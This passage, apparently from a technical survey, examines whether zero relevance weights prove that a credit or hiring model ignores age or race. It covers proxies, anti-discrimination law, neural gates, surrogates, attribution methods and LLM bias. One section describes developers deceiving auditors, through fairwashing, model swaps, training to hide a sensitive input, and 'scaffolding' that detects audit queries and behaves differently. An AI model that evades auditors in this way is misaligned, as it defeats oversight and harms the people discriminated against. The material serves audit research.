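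Removing the attribute does not always leave a strong proxy. Datta and colleagues trained a tree on 125 Japanese credit applications that came with an expert's rules, one of which rejected unemployed, unmarried women. With gender removed from the inputs, the tree's decisions had an association of only 0.005 with it. The strongest association with gender they report for any of the tree's steps was 0.020, for unemployment, which a lender could defend as relevant to repayment.

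The companion paper *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta et al., 2017) reports that its method finds more proxy uses than a simpler procedure that deletes every input associated with the attribute.

In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) adapt the definition to linear models. An intermediate calculation becomes any sum of the model's terms, each multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. Its association is its squared correlation with the attribute, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output. They advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05. An association of 0.05 is a correlation of about 0.22, enough to pick the right one of two equal groups 59% of the time in the example above. The lender's model f = 0.9x₂ has an association of 0.64 with age and an influence of 1, so it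 far exceeds both thresholds even though its weight on age is zero.

A model whose output is independent of age can also fail. With ρ = 0.9, the score f = x₂ − ρx₁ is independent of age, but its postcode term has an association of 0.81 with age and an influence of 5.3. The influence exceeds 1 because the age term cancels most of the variation in the postcode term.

Yeom and colleagues applied their method to two sets of data on crime.

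- **Chicago's Strategic Subject List** scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. The creator of the model said that it avoided variables that could lead to discrimination. Yeom and colleagues could not inspect it, so they audited a linear imitation that explained about 80% of the variation in its scores. They found only weak proxies for race. Calculations with an association of at least 0.02 had an influence of up to 0.23, but at 0.04 the figure fell to 0.04.
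- **Communities and Crime** covers 1,994 American communities. Yeom and colleagues removed the columns that measured race directly and predicted violent crime from the other 90. A combination of 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 with race, while the best single input reached 0.73.

In the second data set, the predictions had an association of 0.65 with race, compared with 0.48 for the actual crime rate. Yeom and colleagues conclude that the model amplifies bias. But some increase is expected from any least-squares model, because its predictions leave out random variation in crime that has little to do with race.

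### When invariance is the property wanted

For some purposes, these proxies do not matter. A rule may forbid a lender to base a decision on age itself, so that two applicants who differ only in age must get the same score. A zero weight guarantees this for every such pair. Requiring the scores to be independent of age could conflict with such a rule, because the lender can cancel the information in postcode only by using age. Requiring independence can also be unfair to individuals. Yeom and colleagues give the example of someone "repairing" a discriminatory policing model by lowering the risk scores of some members of the disadvantaged race until the group averages match, which leaves the other members no better off.

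A correlated input may also be a legitimate basis for a decision. Grabowicz and colleagues cite graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more selective departments. The process was judged legal, although department choice was related to gender. Datta and colleagues point out that banning every input that predicts a sensitive attribute would rule out most models, because with enough inputs almost any attribute is predictable. Tschantz warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag many harmless inputs as proxies. Output invariance avoids these disputes because an auditor can verify it from the model alone, without deciding which correlations are acceptable.

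This argument is convincing when the remaining inputs have their own connection to repayment, as income does. It is weaker for Fagan's bank, whose two inputs predict default only because they reveal divorce. Fagan proposes that lenders remove proxies when this does not reduce accuracy, and that courts prefer the model with less proxy power when two models predict equally well.

Invariance is also the right property when a spurious marker might change on its own. Suppose a model predicts the severity of lung disease from X-rays. In the training data, a clinic with sicker patients stamps a watermark on its images. Let x₁ be 1 for the half of the images with a watermark and −1 for the rest, and let x₂ measure visible lung damage. As before, the correlation is 0.8 and severity is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + noise. If the clinic stops using the watermark, x₁ becomes −1 for every image.

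| Model | Error beyond the noise in training | Error beyond the noise after the watermark disappears |
|---|---|---|
| f = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0 | 0.50 |
| f = 0.9x₂ | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The model that uses the watermark now underestimates severity by 1 for every patient at that clinic. The invariant model's errors depend only on x₂ and the true severity, so they stay the same when only x₁ changes.

That guarantee has two limits. First, if the software that measures lung damage mistakes part of the watermark for damage, removing the watermark also changes x₂. The auditor has to check everything computed from the image, not just that the watermark column has zero weight. Second, 0.4 of the 0.9 weight on x₂ stands in for the clinic. If the clinic's patients are still sicker than others but no longer have more visible damage, the correlation between x₁ and x₂ falls to zero and the error of f = 0.9x₂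 rises from 0.09 to 0.41, while f = 0.5x₂ would have an error of 0.25.

A failing sensor is a similar case. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are readings from two thermometers on the same machine, and one thermometer starts to read four standard deviations too high.

| Model | Shift in the output if thermometer 1 fails | Shift in the output if thermometer 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| f = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 2 | 2 |
| f = 0.9x₂ | 0 | 3.6 |

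If thermometer 1 is the one likely to fail, a zero weight on it fully protects the model from that failure. But it also makes the model more vulnerable to a fault in thermometer 2, and it does not help if a power cut disables both.

If a lender's model gives race zero weight but uses postcode, which is a proxy for race, Black and White applicants with the same postcode and other inputs are guaranteed the same score. But in a segregated city, few pairs of applicants differ only in race. The guarantee also doesn't address the complaint that people in mostly Black neighbourhoods pay more for credit, because it holds even when everyone in those neighbourhoods pays more, including White residents.

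### Treatment and effect in law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, where a protected attribute is used as a ground for a decision, from disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms a protected group without sufficient justification. A zero weight on race is useful evidence against a claim of disparate treatment, but it does not answer a claim of disparate impact, which concerns outcomes.

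The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removes the "effects test" and states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The National Consumer Law Center quotes new official commentary under which neutral criteria are unlawful only when lenders use them as intentional proxies. A zero weight on race therefore covers more of what the federal rule requires than it did before, but it does not show why the lender included postcode.

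The courts may still overturn the rule. One lawsuit is pending in Washington, D.C., and two organisations filed another in Massachusetts on October 29, according to a press release from the NCLC, which represents the two organisations (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction. The Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) (2026) proposed removing its rules on discriminatory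 effects and leaving the question to the courts.

Even after these changes, liability for effects remains under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, according to the law-firm publication Financial Services Perspectives (2026). The Supreme Court has recognised this liability for employment and housing but has never ruled on whether it applies to credit. A mortgage lender may therefore still have to justify its use of postcode, even if its model's weight on race is exactly zero.

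The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000, which applies to goods and services offered to the public, prohibits less favourable treatment on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. It also prohibits neutral criteria that put people of a particular origin at a disadvantage, unless the criteria are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A zero weight on ethnicity does not show that a model's other criteria meet that condition.

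Using a neighbourhood as a stand-in for ethnic origin can count as direct discrimination in the EU. In the CHEZ case of 2015, an electricity company in Bulgaria had placed its meters six metres or more above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where residents could not read them. The Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. It also held that the directive protected the shopkeeper who brought the complaint, although she was not Roma.

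## Whether the weights describe the model that is deployed

In the examples so far, the relevance weights belong to the model that scores applicants, and its inputs are the fields on the application form. In real systems, a preparation step may mix age into other numbers before they reach the model, in which case premise 2 holds for those numbers but not for the form. The weights may also belong to an older version of the model or to a surrogate, and then premise 4 fails.

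### When the deployed model has the weights

If the lender deploys a kernel model with zero weight on age, the proof of invariance applies to the numbers the kernel receives. Suppose a program turns each form into two numbers. The model gives one zero weight, and the score is 0.9 times the other. Age (x₁) and the postcode index (x₂) have a correlation of 0.8.

| Preparation step | Number with zero weight | Number the model uses | Score |
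|---|---|---|---|
| None | x₁ | x₂ | 0.9x₂ |
| Principal components | (x₁ − x₂)/√2 | (x₁ + x₂)/√2 | 0.64x₁ + 0.64x₂ |
| Whitening, age first | x₁ | (x₂ − 0.8x₁)/0.6 | 1.5x₂ − 1.2x₁ |
| Filling in a missing postcode from age | x₁ | 0.8x₁ | 0.72x₁ |
| Encoding postcode relative to the average for the applicant's age | x₁ | x₂ − 0.8x₁ | 0.9x₂ − 0.72x₁ |

Principal components are uncorrelated weighted sums that replace the original inputs. Whitening also makes the inputs uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Many of the selection theorems require independent inputs, which gives analysts a reason to use these methods. The version in the table leaves age as it is and replaces postcode with the part that age does not predict. The "age" column then has zero weight, yet an extra standard deviation of age lowers the score by 1.2. If the program starts with postcode and adjusts age instead, a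 zero weight on the adjusted age does remove age from the model.

When the program fills in missing postcodes, invariance fails only for applicants who left the postcode blank. An auditor who tests only complete applications would not notice the failure.

If the preparation steps are linear, the prepared numbers can be written as Ax, where age is the first entry of x. With the relevance weights on the diagonal of a matrix B, the score is f(BAx). Age has no effect if the first column of BA is all zeros, which means that every prepared number that includes age has zero weight. The lender can also delete the age field before any preparation starts. If any scores change, a later step was using age.

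Age can also enter through another part of the model, such as the linear term θx₁ in f(x) = g(x₂) + θx₁. The lender may also approve applicants when g(x₂) exceeds a threshold t(x₁) that depends on age, in which case the decision depends on age even though the score g(x₂) does not.

Retraining replaces g(β₁x₁, β₂x₂) with g′(β₁′x₁, β₂′x₂), and β₁′ may be nonzero even if β₁ was zero. Under the linear ARD rule, a useless input gets zero weight 68% of the time. If the lender refits the model every month on new applicants, the chance that such an input gets zero weight in all twelve months is about 1%. A certificate therefore has to specify which version of the model it covers.

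A dishonest company could also show the auditor one model and deploy another. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies companies whose deployed model agrees with the audited one only on the samples that the auditor inspected, and finds that larger audits limit this manipulation but do not eliminate it. The paper concerns differences in outcomes between groups, but the same swap would defeat a certificate based on weights. An auditor who has the certified model can recompute a random sample of live scores and look for mismatches. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that the chance of catching altered outputs depends on how many the company altered and how many the auditor verifies. For example, if 20 of 1,000 live scores come from a different model, an auditor who recomputes 50 has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them, compared with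 5% if only one score comes from a different model.

### Neural networks with input gates

The first layer of a standard neural network computes

h = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where φ is a fixed curve and w₁ is a column of weights, one for each hidden unit. If every entry of w₁ is zero, h does not depend on age, and neither does anything that the later layers compute from h. A zero column therefore proves invariance, provided that the inputs enter only through this layer. *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (2020) penalises only the first layer for this reason. The converse is false, because two hidden units with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights cancel each other.

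Ordinary training rarely produces a zero column. According to *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), adding a lasso penalty to gradient descent does not make the input weights sparse in practice, so analysts have to apply a cutoff afterwards. The paper instead multiplies each input by a gate

z = max(0, min(1, μ + ε))

where ε is random noise, drawn afresh during training, and μ is a number that the network learns. A penalty on the probability that the gate is open pushes μ down. After training, the analyst removes the noise, so any μ at or below zero gives a gate of exactly zero. The optimiser doesn't have to hit a single point, as it does with an ordinary weight, because a whole range of values gives zero.

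The deployed network has to run with the noise off, because a gate with μ = −0.2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5 is open 34% of the time during training. When the signal is weak, the paper recommends stopping early and using a cutoff, such as 0.5. A gate of 0.3 then counts as closed, but the analyst still has to set it to zero.

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, close two paths with one number. Their model is f(x) = θᵀx + g(x), a linear part plus a neural network. It puts a lasso penalty on θ and requires every first-layer weight from input j to satisfy

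|W_jk| ≤ M|θⱼ|

If θⱼ = 0, neither part uses input j. With M = 10 and θⱼ = 0.02, the network's first-layer weights for that input can be as large as 0.2. After each gradient step, a further step enforces the constraint and can set θⱼ to exactly zero.

Lemhadri and colleagues added 13 columns of noise to the 13 inputs in the Boston housing data. The model with the lowest test error kept 12 of the real inputs and one noise column. They treat changes of representation, such as converting a time series to frequencies, as preprocessing. Each frequency combines readings from many times, so a zero weight on one frequency does not make the model ignore any particular reading.

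A small gate is much weaker evidence than a closed one, because later weights can undo it. Suppose age enters a network through a gate c and a hidden unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v:

f(x₁) = v · max(0, c·w·x₁)

Dividing c by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged, as does dividing w by 1,000 and multiplying v by 1,000. An input can therefore have a large effect even when c or the first-layer weight w is small. Only c = 0 rules out an effect, because zero times any finite number is zero.

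Zou and Tian (2026) point out in *GRIP2* that if the analyst penalises only the first layer, this symmetry lets training reduce the penalty by shrinking the first-layer weights and enlarging the later ones. They therefore penalise the squares of the later weights too, which prevents this. But a small first-layer weight limits an input's effect only if the rest of the network is bounded, much as a long length-scale limits it only if the function's norm is bounded.

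The size of a gate can also depend on its initial value. *FairFS* (2026) reports that the later layers can weaken the gates' influence, so inputs whose gates started larger often still have larger gates after training.

In *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) tested whether gates match the importance of inputs. They trained networks to infer four physiological parameters from seven summary features of simulated brain signals. They compared each feature's gated size with the accuracy lost when they retrained the network without it. Over nine training runs, the rank correlation between the two averaged −0.61 with independent gates and −0.56 with gates that had to add up to one.

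Removing total signal power lowered the share of variance explained by 0.21, about five times as much as removing any other feature. Yet this feature's gated size was the smallest or second smallest of the seven. The gates themselves did little harm to accuracy, since the model explained 0.79 of the variance both without gates and with independent gates.

Redundancy may explain part of the mismatch. If two features carry similar information, a network may use both heavily even though it would need only one of them. But redundancy cannot explain the result for signal power, because the network cannot replace that feature and must be using it if it predicts well. The later layers must have made good use of signal power even though it was a small input.

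A small network computes each of these gates from all seven features, so the gated version of feature 2 is x₂α₂(x₁, x₂, …). Even if the gate on feature 1 were exactly zero, feature 1 could still affect the output by changing the gate on feature 2.

Attention weights have a similar problem. Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, set the attention weight of one input at a time to zero in a trained model. With two inputs, the weight on postcode is

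α₂ = exp(s₂)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

where the attention score s₁ depends on age. Setting α₁ to zero leaves s₁ in this formula. Mehrabi and colleagues rescale the remaining weights so that they again add up to one, which cancels s₁. An auditor who sees a zero attention weight needs to check for that step.

### When the weights belong to a surrogate

Suppose an analyst fits a kernel model as a surrogate to a deployed model's scores. A zero weight on age then describes the surrogate. If age and postcode are perfectly correlated in the data, that weight cannot show whether the deployed model ignores age.

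1. Let model A be f(x) = h(x₁) and model B be f(x) = h(x₂), for some function h that is not constant.
2. Since x₁ = x₂ in the data, each applicant has inputs (t, t) for some number t. Both models give this applicant the score h(t).
3. The analyst therefore has the same table of inputs and scores for both models, and any fitting procedure produces the same surrogate. A procedure with random steps produces the same surrogates with the same probabilities.
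4. Any rule that clears a model on the basis of its surrogate must clear A exactly as often as B. But A uses only age, and B ignores it.

More applicants do not help as long as their inputs agree, and neither does a more flexible surrogate.

Near copies are easier to tell apart here than when the target was repayment, because a model's scores contain no noise. If the deployed model is linear and ρ is below 1, the scores of three applicants normally determine its coefficients exactly. But most surrogates are only approximate. At ρ = 0.99, a surrogate that uses only postcode explains 98% of the variance in the scores of a linear model that uses only age. An analyst could report this close match along with a zero weight on age, the only input the deployed model uses.

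An analyst with access to the deployed model can resolve the ambiguity without the surrogate. For an invented applicant with inputs (2, 0), model A returns h(2) and model B returns h(0). If these differ, one query shows which model is deployed.

### Many models that fit equally well

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* measures how much well-fitting models can differ in their reliance on an input. It defines reliance as the model's error after shuffling that input's values among people, divided by its normal error. A reliance of 1 means that shuffling leaves the error unchanged. *Model class reliance* is the range of reliance over all models in a chosen class whose error is within a set margin of a reference model's.

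Suppose repayment is x₂ plus noise with variance 1, and ρ = 0.99. The model f = x₂ has an error of 1 and a reliance on age of 1. The model f = x₁ has an error of 1.02, but scrambling age raises it to 3, so its reliance is about 2.9. If the margin is 2%, the class contains both models, and an analyst could truthfully present either one.

The paper applies this idea to COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS does not use race explicitly, but critics worried that it might use it through proxies. The data covered 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The class consisted of kernel models that predicted the COMPAS score for violent crime from age, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a felony, race and sex.

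| Inputs scrambled | Range of reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some close imitations of COMPAS therefore need neither race nor sex, but scrambling these inputs could raise the error of others by as much as 56%. An analyst who fitted only one surrogate and found zero weight on race would have missed this second possibility. The paper concludes that race, sex and their proxies play at most a modest role in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one well-fitting model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or their unmeasured proxies. An analyst who sees only the scores cannot check that assumption.

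Later work describes the set of good models in more detail. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) reviews methods that report a distribution of importance across these models, and extends the approach to data that lack a relevant variable. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collects many near-optimal sparse linear models and counts how often each input appears. In a simulation, input 599 appeared in place of input 600, the one that mattered, but the two had similar importance scores. An analyst can see from the whole collection that the two inputs are nearly interchangeable, which a single model with a zero weight on one of them would not show.

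A company could also search this set for a surrogate that makes its model look fair, a practice called fairwashing. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) measures the risk by how much unfairness varies among surrogates that imitate a model closely.

### Models trained to conceal what they use

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) showed in *You Shouldn't Trust Me* that developers can also change the deployed model itself so that explanations of it look harmless. They gave trained neural networks extra training with a penalty on the slope of the loss with respect to a sensitive input, then applied six popular methods that rank inputs by importance. In census data used to predict income, one of these methods, SHAP, initially ranked gender among the five most important inputs for about 3,800 people. After the extra training, it did so for almost nobody. Accuracy changed little, and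 six measures of unfairness showed no consistent pattern of change.

A penalty on slopes need not remove an input's effect. Code gender as 0 or 1 and consider

f(x₁) = 3x₁² − 2x₁³

The slope of the output with respect to gender is zero at both 0 and 1, so a method that measures slopes only at real data points finds no effect, even though changing gender from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0 to 1.

This trick probably does not explain all of the results. Integrated gradients, another of the six methods, adds up slopes along a path between two points and would detect the jump, but it also ranked gender much lower after the extra training. Some of the modified networks may therefore have responded less to gender itself and more to its proxies. Rankings and group outcomes alone are not enough to distinguish that shift from concealment.

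Dimanov and colleagues also cite a "scaffolding" attack on SHAP and another method, LIME. Both methods query a model on altered copies of real cases, many of which look unrealistic. The attacker adds a detector that recognises such copies:

f(x) = biased(x) if x looks real, and harmless(x) otherwise

In tests on crime and credit data, the biased part discriminated heavily by race or another protected attribute, but the explanations did not show that attribute as important.

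The attack makes it hard to audit a model with a surrogate when inputs are strongly correlated. Data from real applicants may not show whether the model uses age or postcode, because the two usually vary together. Invented applicants can vary them independently, but a model designed to deceive auditors can detect these applicants and treat them differently. An auditor who can read the deployed model's formula avoids both problems.

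### Language models

A language model receives text, so it usually has no separate input for age or race that a developer could give zero weight. A lender could make the model exactly invariant to a labelled age field by deleting that field from every prompt. But if the application says the applicant graduated in 1974, the model can still infer that the applicant is old.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied this kind of inference in hiring. They took anonymised résumés and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The colleges were of similar standing and in the same cities, but some were historically Black, such as Howard, and others were mostly White, such as Georgetown. The models' interview decisions became biased in favour of candidates linked to the historically Black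 colleges, but the neutral-sounding justifications in their written reasoning did not reveal this.

A college may also signal prestige or region, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge. Their best evidence that race mattered comes from changing the models' internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Using a separate set of synthetic examples, they found the direction u along which average activations differed between Black and White people, scaled to length 1. They then replaced each activation v with

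v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edited activation always satisfies v′·u = b, so it carries no information along u. Across their hiring tests, this and a similar edit for gender usually reduced the bias to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%.

The edit works much like a zero weight, but on a direction inside the model instead of an input. Later layers that receive v′ cannot respond to what v contained along u. They may still respond to race through other directions or nonlinear combinations of them, so the algebra guarantees invariance only to the component along u. The small remaining bias is evidence about how the model responds to race, but only for the résumés and prompts tested.

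Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, found the same kind of inference in ordinary conversation. They wrote matched pairs of conversations that never stated the user's race, gender or age and differed only in hints about the user, such as foods or hobbies. They then asked five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for film recommendations. Depending on the model, four to seven of the nine sets of hints significantly changed the recommendations. Hints that the user was Black or a child affected all five models, while hints that the user was White affected none.

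Yan and colleagues found that larger changes in a model's activations went with larger changes in its recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the direction associated with a hint often reduced the hint's influence more than telling the model to ignore demographics did. But whether they could remove one attribute's influence and leave the others intact depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

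Even testing for invariance is harder with text, because an auditor cannot change race alone. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares four ways of signalling a user's identity: first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. The conclusions about bias differ depending on the cue. A developer who reports that a model ignores race therefore has to say which cues they changed in their tests.

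## Other tests of whether a model ignores an input

A lender whose model has no relevance weights, or has small but nonzero ones, needs another way to show that the model ignores age. Each test below suits one of the three senses of "ignores", so the analyst has to decide which claim to support before choosing a test. In the examples, age (x₁) and the postcode index (x₂) are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9 unless another value is given.

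### Changing age and nothing else

The most direct test of output invariance is to change only the age on an application and see whether the score changes. This requires no repayment data and no assumptions about the population. The auditor should try every permitted age, even when no applicant has that combination of age and postcode.

The number of queries needed depends on how abruptly the score can change, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Suppose the score can change by at most L for each unit of age, and some age moves it by ε. The score must then also differ from its original value at every age within ε/L of that one. A random age from a range of length δ falls in this stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ), if the whole stretch lies inside the range. The chance that at least one of n random ages does so is

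1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L = 1, the range is four standard deviations and the effect is 0.1, testing 45 random ages detects the effect 90% of the time.

That covers a single applicant, and the model may respond to age only at other postcodes. When several inputs vary together, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues with ten inputs and L = 1, about 20,000 queries detect a 1% change in the output over 90% of the time.

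When L is known for both inputs, a grid of queries can bound how much age affects the score. Suppose the auditor queries every point on a grid with spacing h and finds that changing only the age never changes the score between grid points. Each application is within h/2 of a grid point in both inputs, so its score differs from that point's score by at most Lh. Changing only the age therefore moves the score by at most 2Lh anywhere in the grid's range. With h = 0.01 and a range from −3 to 3 for each input, this takes about 361,000 queries for two inputs and about 6 × 10²⁷ for ten.

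### The dispute over permutation

Permutation importance is a test that requires less computation. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The analyst shuffles the age column among applicants and records how much the prediction error grows.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) argues that permuting features to measure their importance is misleading when inputs are correlated. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome with ten inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked these two above three others with the same true effect, and often above an input with a 20% larger effect. Linear models ranked them correctly.

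They used a simpler example to trace the error to extrapolation. In it, y = x₁ + noise, and x₂ has no effect on y but is strongly correlated with x₁. The 200 training points lie along the diagonal, so no point combines a high x₁ with a low x₂. In that empty corner, some trees predict from the nearest points with high x₁, and others from the nearest points with low x₂. The forest's average therefore depends on x₂ there. Shuffling moves many points into the empty corners, so x₂ appears important.

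The later version of the paper, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), states the objection in its title, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) add in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that shuffled data may contain retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

The objection is sound if the analyst wants to know which inputs matter in the data. If the question is whether the output is invariant to x₂, the test's result is correct, because the forest does respond to x₂ in the empty corners, and x₂ will affect the score of any applicant who falls there. An auditor should therefore keep the off-data points but report how far any failure lies from real applicants. A response to age that appears only for combinations of inputs no real person could have harms nobody, but it still rules out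 certifying invariance.

Borgonovo and colleagues themselves report the mathematical result that supports this use. Let f be the model, and let x₁′ be the age of a randomly chosen applicant. The index

τ′ = ½ E[(f(x₁′, x₂) − f(x₁, x₂))²]

is zero if and only if the model does not depend on age. For a linear model with a coefficient of b₁ on age, τ′ = b₁², whatever the correlation. An auditor who computes it from a finite sample still checks only the pairs that the shuffles produce.

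To avoid extrapolation, Borgonovo and colleagues convert each input to normal scores, predict age from the other inputs, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the results back to ages. If the converted inputs are jointly normal, the new points have the same distribution as the real ones. In effect, each applicant gets a new age drawn from people with the same postcode. The index then becomes b₁²(1 − ρ²). For a model that uses only age, f = x₁, it falls from 1 at ρ = 0 to 0.02 at ρ = 0.99, although the model depends on age equally in both cases.

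An auditor also has to measure the change in the model's output, not the change in its error. Suppose repayment is x₂ + noise and the model is f = x₂ − 0.9x₁, where x₁ is age. The mean squared error beyond the noise is 0.81 both before and after shuffling age, because the age term adds the same error on average with the wrong ages as with the right ones. Permutation importance is therefore zero, even though the model uses age.

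Hooker and Mentch recommend other measures, such as removing the input, retraining the model and recording how much the error grows. In bicycle rental data, temperature ranked high on permutation importance but low on a measure based on retraining, presumably because other inputs could replace it. Retraining shows whether a model needs the input to be accurate, but it creates a new model, so it cannot show whether the deployed one uses the input.

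### Formal verification

To check whether a model ignores age, a formal verifier computes a bound on how much the score can change when only the applicant's age changes. The bound holds for every application in the permitted range of inputs. The verifier works from the model's formula, so the correlation between age and postcode does not affect the result.

Tree ensembles are the easiest case. If no tree splits on age, the ensemble is exactly invariant to it. For a neural network with one hidden layer,

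f(x) = Σₖ vₖ max(0, wₖ₁x₁ + wₖ₂x₂ + bₖ)

a simple bound takes three steps.

1. Raising age by d changes the sum inside unit k by wₖ₁d.
2. The function max(0, ·) has a slope between 0 and 1, so the unit's output changes by at most |wₖ₁|d.
3. The score therefore changes by at most d × Σₖ |vₖwₖ₁|.

This bound may be much too large. If two hidden units cancel exactly, with vₖwₖ₁ equal to 0.3 and −0.3, age has no effect, but the bound is 0.6d. In deeper networks, this overestimate builds up from layer to layer.

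A more precise verifier checks each combination of on and off units separately. Within each combination the network is linear, so the verifier can compute the effect of age exactly. But 30 units allow up to 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. Verifiers can often rule out large groups at once, but the work can still grow exponentially with the number of units.

A verifier may prove a bound, find two applications that disprove it, or run out of time. If it runs out of time, the auditor has learned nothing about the model. A proved bound is a certificate for the stated range. For an ordinary trained network, the bound will usually be positive, so it limits the effect of age but doesn't prove that the model ignores age.

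### Feature attributions

Attribution methods divide a model's score for one applicant among the inputs. Analysts often treat an attribution near zero as a sign that the model ignores that input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took attributions near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival.

They show that this inference is unreliable for any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score in a baseline population. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most popular methods, have both properties.

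Suppose the score is (x₁² − 1) + x₂. These two properties imply that the attribution for age is x₁² − 1 minus its average, and that average is zero. An applicant one standard deviation older than average therefore gets an attribution of exactly 0 for age, but the score would be 3 points higher if the same applicant were two standard deviations older than average.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version. For any applicant and any two ways the score might respond to small changes in age, such as not at all or steeply, a rich enough class of models contains a model of each kind with the same attribution for that applicant. The proof keeps the model fixed near the applicant and changes it elsewhere until the attribution has the desired value. In the worst case, a rule based on the attribution therefore cannot distinguish the two kinds better than random guessing. The theorem does not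 require correlated inputs.

The theorem leaves open whether ordinary trained models cause the same problem, so the paper also reports tests on neural networks, using five tabular and three image data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance at detecting whether a small change in an input affected the output. Simple slopes did better on some of the tabular data.

The theorem applies to the attribution of a single applicant. In the example above, the attribution is zero only for applicants exactly one standard deviation from the average age, so an auditor checking many applicants would notice the effect. But querying the model directly is a simpler test.

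*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make standard attributions fail, even for very simple functions. It proposes attributing the output to groups of inputs instead, so age and postcode would get a joint score.

### Sensitivity and projection for Gaussian processes

Cai counts sensitivity and projection measures among the more principled alternatives to ARD. Both use the predictions of a fitted Gaussian process instead of its length-scales.

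Paananen and colleagues propose two sensitivity measures. The KL method moves one input by 0.0001 at each training point and measures how much the predicted distribution of the outcome changes. If the noise is normal, this is approximately the slope of the prediction divided by its standard deviation. The VAR method varies the input over values that are plausible given the other inputs and computes the variance of the predictions.

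In the simulation with eight equally important curves, both methods rated all eight inputs almost equally when the inputs were normally distributed. With uniformly distributed inputs, they still rated the more strongly curved functions higher, but by less than ARD did. On four real regression data sets and one classification data set, small models built from the two methods' top-ranked inputs predicted better than small models built from ARD's. The two methods' rankings also tended to vary less than ARD's from one training sample to another.

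Neither measure can certify invariance. The KL method tests the model only close to the training points. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model has a threshold far from the observed data, its slopes are low at every data point even though its predictions may vary widely. The VAR method covers a larger range, but for a linear model it gives b₁²(1 − ρ²), which shrinks as the correlation gets stronger, as restricted shuffling does.

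Piironen and Vehtari measure how well the other inputs can replace a given one. They fit a full model and then a smaller model without the input, choosing the smaller model's length-scales so that its predictions match those of the full model as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch is the projection error. In the simulation with eight curves, leaving out any one of them caused about the same error on average.

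If age and postcode are copies of each other, a model without age can reproduce the full model's predictions in the data, so the projection error for age is zero even when the full model uses age heavily. The zero error therefore shows that the lender could remove age, not that the model ignores it. Projection is closer to a test of predictive irrelevance, except that its target is the full model's prediction rather than repayment.

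### Testing whether age helps to predict repayment

Tests of predictive irrelevance use repayment data and don't require access to the lender's model. Most test for full conditional independence, a stronger property than predictive irrelevance.

Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no test of whether age and repayment are independent given the postcode index works without further assumptions when the index is continuous. If a test reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which age and repayment are conditionally independent, it also reports dependence at most 5% of the time when they are dependent, however strong the dependence and however many applicants there are.

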